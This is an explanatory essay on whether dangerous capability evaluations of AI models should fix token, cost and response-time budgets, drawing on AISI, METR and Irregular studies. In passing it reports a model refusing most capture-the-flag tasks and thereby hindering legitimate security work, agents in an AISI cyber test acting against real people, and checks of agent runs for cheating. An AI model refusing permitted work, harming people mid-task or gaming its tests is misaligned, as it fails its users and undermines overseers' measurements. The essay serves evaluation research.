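# Should dangerous capability evaluations fix latency and inference compute budgets?

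## What a capability test measures, and how compute and response time enter it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, making a biological weapon or committing fraud by phone. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, usually to inform a decision about releasing a model. The result depends on both the model and the test conditions, including how much computing the model may use while it works on a task (its inference compute) and how quickly it has to respond (its latency).

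An ordinary benchmark measures the share of a set of tasks that a model completes. A dangerous capability evaluation has to connect that performance to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, compared with the tools that actor already has. How much a model helps can differ between steps towards harm. In one study the paper describes, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants, AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed the physical laboratory work.

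Cyber tests are easier to automate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find a way into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. It also runs a longer exercise, a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation.

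Developers test their own models and sometimes involve outside organizations. In 2026, Anthropic gave AISI a version of its Mythos Preview model to test, and in March of that year METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers have committed in advance to basing some decisions on the results of capability tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI announced in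 *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. These rules may still change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

If test conditions keep a model's score below a threshold it could otherwise reach, the developer may release the model without the safeguards its real ability requires. Conditions more generous than any attacker could arrange may lead the developer to restrict legitimate users to prevent an attack that nobody could carry out.

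### Kinds of budget

A budget is any limit on a test run. The most common unit is the token, a piece of text that is roughly three quarters of an English word. Models read input tokens and write output tokens. Many also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering, and the user often never sees these.

It matters a good deal which of these a limit covers. An AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many turns, normally rereads the history of the run at every turn, so its input grows much faster than the new text. If each of 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the run contains 100,000 tokens of new text, but by the end the model has read about 2.45 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, counts input, output and reasoning tokens together, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens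 per run, depending on the benchmark.

Evaluators can instead limit the number of turns, the elapsed time, the money spent or the number of attempts. These units are hard to convert into one another. To put published limits on a common scale, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate from their own runs how many tokens a model uses before reaching them. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, came to about 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 a turn, most of them presumably from rereading the history of the run. A limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to about 7.3 million tokens.

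Evaluations usually apply several limits at once. The AISI study also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call and allowed at most 999 submitted answers per run. This makes results harder to interpret, because a turn cap or timeout can make performance appear to level off when more tokens would still have helped.

METR (2026) surveys ways to score AI agents and uses the broader term "expenditure", which can mean money, tokens or time. METR thinks the figure should ideally include everything the agent uses, including for any experiments it runs. METR also recommends telling the agent its budget, because a person with a week to work plans differently from a person with a day. It is unclear how much knowing the budget affects AI agents.

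### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with a budget of ten million tokens can use them all in one run (serial compute) or divide them among ten independent runs (parallel compute). One long run gives the model room to explore, find a mistake and go back. Independent runs each start afresh, but doing more of them raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Evaluators call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

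The same number of tokens can produce very different results depending on how they are divided between runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 5 million tokens with ten runs of 500,000. The average success rate across six models was 41.7% with the single run and 60.6% with ten runs, counting a question as solved if any run succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, dividing 30 million tokens the same way raised the rate only from 67.3% to 70.1%. This is probably because exam questions are self-contained, so a fresh guess can help, while software repairs take many steps that build on each other. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget than older ones.

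To use in practice the ability that a pass@10 score measures, someone has to pick the right answer out of the ten. They can do this themselves or use a verifier, which is any method of telling right answers from wrong ones, such as running the code.

### The arithmetic of response time

Latency is the time between what a model observes and its response. For a single reply the sum is simple:

*response time = wait for the first token + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second)*

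The wait for the first token includes network delay, any queueing at the server and the time taken to process the input. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft set of definitions, separates this wait from the average time for each later token. At 50 milliseconds per token, a model writes 20 tokens a second.

A model that generates 100 tokens a second can produce at most 100 tokens, or about 75 words, during a one-second pause, and only if the first token arrives instantly. If the first token takes 0.4 seconds, the limit drops to 60 tokens. In a spoken conversation, the model can start talking before it has finished writing, so the pause limits only what it writes before the first spoken word, which for many models includes their reasoning. At the same speed, a million output tokens take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A budget of a million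 total tokens, which counts input as well as output, usually takes much less time because servers can process input in parallel but must generate output one token at a time.

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token from the time to the first *answer* token, which for a reasoning model includes the time spent reasoning. Since November 2026, the firm's output speed figure has also included the initial wait, so using that figure in the formula above and adding the wait separately would count the wait twice.

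An agent's elapsed time is the sum of these response times over all its turns, plus the time its tools take to run. There can be a further delay before an action takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in games that keep running, distinguishes response latency from "action age", the time from the observation until the game applies the action.

Running attempts in parallel avoids much of this delay. Ten runs that each write 100,000 tokens use the same million output tokens as one long run, but at 100 tokens a second they finish in about 17 minutes if the servers can run them all at full speed. Choosing among the results adds some time. Under a one-second limit, a hundred copies of the model could write 10,000 tokens in total, but each copy could write only 100. A limit on response time therefore tightly caps serial compute but barely limits parallel compute.

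### Why reasoning models made the question pressing

Budgets mattered less when models began their answers straight away. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed its accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily each time the compute per question was multiplied. Other developers followed with reasoning models, and what a model could do came to depend partly on how much compute the user was willing to pay for. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this shift in compute from training models to running them may have profound effects on AI governance.

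A small token budget can reduce a reasoning model's score to zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that one such model produced no answers to a set of hard science questions under limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. A zero under those limits doesn't measure how much science the model knows. Raising an already large budget can also change results. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

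Reasoning also takes time. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second delays its answer by 20 seconds, so the setting that gives the best score on a written test may be useless during a phone call.

### Ability offline and ability live

Most capability tests run offline with a paused clock, meaning the test environment stays unchanged while the model generates its response. The evaluator can also allow as many attempts as they can afford. With a running clock, the environment keeps changing while the model generates its response.

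A model may be unable to do live what it can do offline with unlimited sampling. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tasks on simulated websites and in games, such as winning an auction before the bidding closed. With the clock paused and high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. With the clock running, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. The tasks were harmless, and an attack that can run unattended overnight would not put a model under the same time pressure, so these results do not establish that performance would drop this much for every threat.

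The other claim is that offline tests may miss an ability that appears in live use. This can happen if the evaluator sets a tight token limit and real users let the model work for longer. The form of the test can also hide an ability. For example, an evaluator who grades a written script for a fraudulent call cannot see whether the model would adjust its story when the victim hesitates. CSIS points out more generally that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks, laboratories or crises.

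### What it would mean to fix a budget

"Fixing" a budget can mean holding it constant, so that every model gets, say, 2.5 million tokens per task. It can also mean specifying the budget and disclosing it. An evaluator can do one without the other, by giving each model a different budget and publishing them all, or by using the same budget for years without stating it.

Holding one quantity constant also lets others vary. If two models each use their full limit of a million output tokens, one writing 100 tokens a second will take 2.8 hours and one writing 50 will take 5.6, and their costs may differ by more than a factor of two. An evaluator who wants a constant budget has to choose a unit for it, such as tokens, hours or dollars.

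There are four main views on how to set the limits, all compatible with disclosure. The simplest is to give every model the same budget, which METR describes as the typical way of reporting most evaluations. The second is to test at the highest budget an attacker could afford, so that a low score is reassuring. The third is to match the limits to the threat, giving a model about a second to reply in a test of telephone fraud but days to work in a test of network intrusion. The fourth is to report a curve of performance across many budgets. The AI researcher Noam Brown proposed this in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, arguing that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety.

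## The case for one fixed budget

AISI gives every model the same published budget, 2.5 million tokens per task, when it tracks how fast AI is getting better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. With that budget, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated that the leading models' time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

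AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens is low and understates what models can do, but accepts this so that it can compare results over time. The limit also helps because without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so a tight budget only postpones the need for harder tasks.

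### What a common budget makes possible

If two developers test their models at different budgets, a difference in scores may come from the models or from the budgets. METR quotes an extreme example from Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agents That Matter* (2025). AlphaCode, a programming system, solved close to 0% of problems on a single try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents, cites the same work for the point that repeated sampling can confound comparisons between agent designs, since an agent may look better designed when it has only had more tries. McFadyen and colleagues, who like Brown want results reported across a range of budgets, still recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

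A capability threshold also needs a definite test. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model completes a quarter of a set of attack tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold doesn't specify a token budget, the developer and an outside evaluator can both test this model carefully and disagree about whether it requires the extra safeguards.

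An open budget also lets evaluators see some results before deciding when to stop. A developer keen to release could stop at 2 million tokens, and a group that wanted to raise the alarm could continue until the model succeeded. Neither has to be dishonest, because it is easy to decide that a test has run long enough when the result is welcome. Setting the budget beforehand removes this choice and lets someone else repeat the test. However, the evaluator still picks the tasks and the scaffold, and a developer could commit to a low budget from the start.

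### The comparison with timed examinations

Human examinations also impose common limits. On each of two days at the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper, without talking to each other. The exam is a useful way to rank students because they all work under the same rules, even though a student who fails might have succeeded with a week and a library. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao used the Olympiad to argue that the capability of current AI tools varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources they get and how people report the results.

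OpenAI tested a model on the Math Olympiad's problems under the contestants' time limits. Its researcher Alexander Wei wrote, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that the model had solved five of the six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. But a time limit still allows many copies of a model to work at once. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that models often generate several solutions and submit the best, which she compared to several students working separately and then handing in one answer. The Olympiad's president said that the organisation could not validate how much compute the models had used. A fair exam for models would therefore have to limit the time, the number of attempts, and either tokens or money.

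The comparison with exams is limited because an examiner mostly wants to rank candidates, whereas someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants to know what a model could do for a person who ignores the test's rules.

Students also know how long they have, and METR's proposal to tell models their budget would let them pace themselves too. Some benchmarks already do this. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and the agent can check what remains at any point. Tokens are weighted to reflect cost. Compared with new input, output counts twice as much and input cached from earlier turns counts a tenth as much. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives models a set of problems with one shared budget, and reports that they struggle to use it sensibly. Telling a model its budget may therefore make the test fairer, but the model may still pace itself poorly.

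### Money and time before a release

One long run is fairly cheap. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run on its cyber tasks, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, which allowed 1,000 turns, paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

The expense comes from the number of runs. A model's results vary between attempts, so an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 a run, a thousand runs would cost $10,000 for a single model, and trying a second scaffold would double that. Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

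A thousand runs is a realistic number. METR makes six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR also has to set up the model, restart failed runs and check for cheating, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR lacks the capacity to cover every notable release, and in May 2026 it had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

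Evaluators may have less time than this before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, and that bigger tests were becoming too expensive to run. Researchers often had to share one rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage caps. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

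A rate limit makes a large token budget slow as well as expensive. If an evaluator could use a million tokens a minute, for example, a thousand runs would take almost five weeks at 50 million tokens each, but less than two days at 2.5 million. Long agent runs also carry safety risks. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI describes pausing its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, reported in August 2026, in which agents acted against real people.

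With limited money, an evaluator may learn more by repeating a modest test than by running an expensive one once. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined agents on seven benchmarks and 35 steps from one agent to a costlier one that appeared more accurate. For 27 of those steps, the data were not enough to establish that accuracy had improved. The paper also tried a staged method that tests many agents a little, then concentrates spending on the promising ones. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, this method reached its target for choosing an agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. It is better suited to choosing between agents than to measuring how dangerous one model is, but an evaluator could use it to pick a scaffold before the main test.

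### Using cost per success to choose a budget

A common budget still has to be some particular number. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* criticises fixed limits on the number of steps for mixing a model's capability with "arbitrary boundaries". It proposes a measure that can make the choice less arbitrary:

*cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes*

On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, even though success rates this low suggest a weak model. The estimates are rough, because a 4% success rate in a few dozen runs means only one or two successes.

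AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the budget increases. The invented figures below, for 100 runs of one task, illustrate why.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $99 | $50 |
| $5 | 30 | $430 | $14 |
| $20 | 35 | $1,440 | $41 |

With a $1 cap, nearly every run stops before the model has made much progress, so the evaluator pays for 98 failures and two successes. A $5 cap gives the model time to finish. Raising it to $20 mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. The extra $1,010 produces five more successes at $202 each, whereas new runs capped at $5 would produce them at $14 each. AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators plot a model's cost per success against the cap and use the lowest point to choose a budget.

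An attacker who could retry freely would also favour that budget. It is less suitable for finding the limit of what a model can do. Cost per success across a set of tasks depends heavily on the easier ones, so the budget that minimises it may be too small for the hardest task, which may be the one that matters for a threshold. Irregular also cautions that when a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the chance of success matters more than the cost. If no run solves a task, cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up. Because prices fall, it also suggests reporting tokens alongside dollars.

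### Security agents under a cost cap

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared AI agents on security tasks at fixed costs. They tested attack with Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and defence with 31 questions about a simulated break-in, which the agent answers by searching a company's security logs. Most runs had a cap of $2.10 per task. To find out what a lower cap would have done, they rescored the completed runs from their records, counting a run as a failure once its spending passed $0.80.

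| Model | Attack, $0.80 cap | Attack, full run | Defence, $0.80 cap | Defence, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Higher spending did not always produce higher scores on the defensive tasks. GPT-5.5 cost almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 13 points lower. In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. On the attack tasks, which are closer to what dangerous capability evaluations measure, the larger budget clearly helped two of the three models. The ranking was the same at both caps, but DeepSeek's lead over Claude shrank from about 20 points to 12. By the study's accounting, DeepSeek's cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, and the four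 additional challenges it solved cost about $4.60 each.

Applying a lower cap to finished runs costs little and lets evaluators compare each model with itself, but it cannot show what a model would do with more than its original budget. Kassianik and colleagues also did not tell the agents their budgets, so they could not determine whether a model told it had only $0.80 would have worked differently.

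Their results also show that an equal budget does not guarantee comparable scores. Under a $2.10 cap, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of Cybench because it refused to attempt most of the tasks. In later runs under the same cap, after the researchers' account had passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, it solved 87.2%, though other conditions may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

### When the cap goes out of date

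A cap that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's. METR used to allow some models 2 million tokens per task. According to a reply in the 2025 discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR chose this limit as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", since agents seemed to stop improving quite early, but the choice was "possibly outdated by now". In March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones.

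An old cap also cuts off the longest tasks first and holds back the newest models most. AISI has found that longer tasks need more tokens and that newer models gain more from a larger budget. The cap can therefore make progress look slower than it is, which is a serious fault in a test meant to track progress.

Defenders of a fixed budget can reply that evaluators should raise the cap on a schedule, perhaps once a year, and rerun older models at the new level. Evaluators could also raise it whenever a check shows that it has become too low. AISI is working on such a check, which tests whether a model stops solving harder tasks as its budget grows.

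Rerunning older models is slow and sometimes impossible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that when METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. A higher cap could cause a similar break in the record. At one to two weeks per evaluation, rerunning 14 models one after another would take roughly three to six months away from testing new models, although familiar models should go faster.

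Evaluators could use less compute by running new models only at the higher cap and working out from the records how they would have scored at the old one, as Kassianik and colleagues did. This continues the old series without rerunning anything. But evaluators who tell models their budgets need separate runs at each cap, because a model may plan differently with a larger budget. Older models would still have no scores at the new cap, and outside evaluators could not test those that developers have withdrawn.

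## The case for testing at the highest budget an attacker could afford

An attacker has no reason to stop at an evaluator's token limit. If a model fails at an attack with 2.5 million tokens but would succeed with 50 million, the test misses a capability available to anyone willing to pay for the extra tokens. On this view, an evaluation should measure the most a model could do for the best-funded attacker its developer is worried about.

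A model that completes an attack on a $1,000 budget has shown that it can do it, but one that fails might still succeed with more money. A failure at $1 million is therefore much more reassuring. It also tells us about poorer attackers, because a model that fails with $1 million is unlikely to succeed with $1,000.

### Why a missed capability may cost more than a false alarm

Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, *M* is the harm from releasing it without safeguards if it does, and *F* is the cost of adding safeguards if it does not. Safeguards are worth adding when

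*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If *M* is 99 times *F*, safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%, and a model's failure on a low-budget test may not bring the probability that low. However, nobody has measured this ratio. If *M* is large enough, no affordable test could justify omitting safeguards.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters later, close accounts or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and whoever holds them can run the model for as long as they like. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only six or seven months behind closed models in cyber ability.

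Some attackers could also far outspend any evaluator. A state could put millions of dollars into a single important target. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, so $5 million would buy about half a million runs.

### Buying capability after training

Ord's argument about governance gives a more general reason to test at high budgets. Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This assumes that training largely determines a model's capability. An early version of Ord's argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), describes the aim as regulating "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If users can buy more capability by spending more on inference, the danger also depends on how the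 model is used.

Forethought gives a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, in which each tenfold increase counts as one order of magnitude:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute*

A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the EU's training-compute threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with nearly 10^27 operations (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), well above the threshold.

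Few people could afford that increase for every task they give a model, but an attacker may need it only once or twice. Ord gives the example of someone who steals a model's weights to get information about chemical or biological weapons. High running costs would deter a business with millions of customers from using the stolen model, but would matter much less to this thief. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume "significant inference compute budgets".

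In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the argument against public benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%. Models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives a higher ratio, roughly 25 times as much inference compute for each tenfold reduction in training compute.

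Going from 10^24 to 10^27 takes three tenfold steps, so these rates imply between 3,000 and 16,000 times the inference compute, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000. The disagreement is over whether a small model can use that much. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period studied and thinks they weaken Ord's argument. Ord also expects plateaus, but notes that developers keep pushing them back. The benchmark data leave out repeated sampling, which is an obvious way for an attacker to use a large budget.

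Extra inference also helps some models and tasks more than others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. A developer therefore cannot work out from training compute alone how much a well-funded attacker could improve a particular model's performance with extra inference.

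### What the developers' frameworks ask for

Developers' safety frameworks generally favour strong elicitation but don't specify how much compute to use. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to approximate what the attackers it has in mind could get out of a model, using the model's most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI also regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound (quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). Even at the most capable settings, the evaluator still has to decide how many turns and attempts to allow, so the test may not use the largest budget.

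Anthropic has changed its policy more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that testers should have enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. It listed scaffolding, fine-tuning (further training) and expert prompting as things such attackers would have, but not inference compute. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because it thought it would fall behind if it slowed down and competitors did not, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on risk reports and outside review of them.

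In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind likewise promises suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations", so that tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with a model. Neither this wording nor OpenAI's specifies a number of tokens or dollars, so a developer could follow either with a budget of 2 million tokens per task or 200 million. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit and, as Ord notes, requires developers to account for inference compute.

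### How falling prices move the ceiling

An attacker can also afford more as prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how quickly the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a fixed set of benchmarks, is falling. For each of several scores on the index, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the lowest cost of reaching that score over time and fitted a trend. The median fall was 73-fold a year. If the cost of an attack fell at that rate, one that costs $10,000 today would cost about $137 in a year.

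The estimates are very uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the trends, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, and found a 32,000-fold fall per year. Most of this came from one score level, where OpenAI's o1 had been extremely expensive to run. Without that level, the weighted average was a 27-fold fall per year.

Other estimates are lower. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) instead tracks companies' posted prices per token, adjusted for model quality, and finds a fall of only about 40% a year.

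| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | $10,000 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | A fixed score on the Intelligence Index | 73-fold | $137 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted, without the outlier | A fixed score on the Intelligence Index | 27-fold | $370 |
| Roodman and Bye | A fixed score on five benchmarks | 13-fold | $770 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | $1,000–$2,000 |
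| *The Price of Intelligence* | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | $6,000 |

The first two studies may disagree less than the table suggests. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. After two years, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. The cost of a capability that has just become dangerous would fall at the fast end of this range. In one case from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by the following August.

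Benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly real attacks get cheaper. Much of the saving comes from distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general.

These large falls come mostly from newer models replacing older ones. *The Price of Intelligence* found that the price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware also benefits from better chips, whose performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). After two years of growth at that rate, $10,000 would buy as much computing as about $22,000 does today. If a developer about to publish weights wants its test result to hold for two years, it could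 therefore test at a little over twice the budget it expects attackers to have. It would also need to allow for better scaffolds.

If an attack costs $1 million with today's best model, a 13-fold annual fall in cost would bring it to about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two, mostly because attackers could switch to newer models. Testing today's model at a high budget gives early warning of what cheaper models may soon do, but restricting today's model would not stop an attacker from using a cheaper one later.

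### Whether there is a maximum to find

If a model keeps improving as its budget grows, a test for its maximum capability never ends. A new scaffold could also raise the result after the evaluator has stopped. OpenAI already accepts this by describing elicitation as a lower bound on capability.

Supporters can answer that the attacker's resources set the limit. An evaluator could, for example, specify a group with $100,000, a month and two skilled operators, then look for the best result this group could get. Spending the whole sum on one long run may not produce that result. Ruiloba Portilla found that the models using the most tokens were often not the highest scorers, so evaluators should count a success at any budget up to the limit.

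Setting the budget at the most an attacker could afford makes the question definite, but answering it can still be too expensive. Giving each of 100 tasks a budget of $1 million would cost up to $100 million. An evaluator could save money by trying every task on a small budget first, then spending more only on the unsolved tasks that matter most to whether the model crosses a capability threshold. Even so, few evaluators could match a state's budget on more than a handful of tasks.

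### Whether a state's budget says anything about criminals

A success that costs $5 million is almost no evidence of what a criminal with $5,000 could do. It may also be weak evidence of added danger from states, because CSIS judges harm by what a model adds to the tools an actor already has, and a government with $5 million to spend on inference could hire skilled hackers instead. The model might make the attack faster or easier to repeat, but an evaluator would have to show this separately.

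The strongest reply is that a model's failure at a high budget also applies to criminals, who have less to spend, so the high-budget test is most useful when the model fails. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can lower the budget until it starts to fail, to estimate roughly what the attack costs. A developer could then respond differently to a $500 attack than to a $5 million one.

### False alarms and safety margins

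A developer that adds safeguards after one rare and expensive success may burden many people who had no intention of attacking anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal to attempt most of Cybench illustrates how safeguards can hinder security researchers, whose legitimate work often resembles an attack. A test with a very large budget might also put every leading model over the threshold, which would make the threshold useless for deciding which models need the most protection.

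If an attack takes $100,000 of inference, a company that runs the model could limit its response to checking the identity of customers who spend heavily and monitoring what they do. An attacker could try to avoid these checks by dividing the work among many accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to monitor.

Another reply is to test at an affordable budget and leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Developers can also act before they are certain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a month before announcing that the model had met the threshold.

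The further the test budget falls below the attacker's, the larger the margin needs to be. AISI's hypothetical model gains 25 percentage points between 2 million and 50 million tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling if the gains are even. Suppose the threshold is 25% and attackers can afford 50 million tokens. If an evaluator tests with 12.5 million tokens, two doublings short, the developer should add safeguards at a score of about 14%. If the evaluator tests with only 2 million, more than four and a half doublings short, the margin is 25 points, and the developer would have to add safeguards even for a model that scored zero.

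## The case for matching budget and response time to each threat

Attackers can be limited by time and number of attempts as well as money. Someone committing fraud by phone has about a second to answer a question, however much they can spend on inference, and someone breaking into a closely watched network may get one try before the defenders shut them out. On this view, an evaluator should start with a particular harm, work out what limits an attacker would face in causing it, and test the model under the same limits.

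The case for matching is that a test better predicts a threat when the model works under the conditions it would face in a real attack. An attacker can search for software flaws in private for weeks, so a large token budget and no limit on response time suit a test of that ability. The same settings would reveal little about an attack over a live phone call, where the model must reply quickly. A small budget might suit the call but would understate how well the model finds flaws.

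Some official guidance supports choosing the settings this way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they design it. It says scoring should be the same for every model, but how far to standardise prompts and inference settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The guidance mainly covers simpler tests, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agent runs.

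### Five quantities that describe a threat

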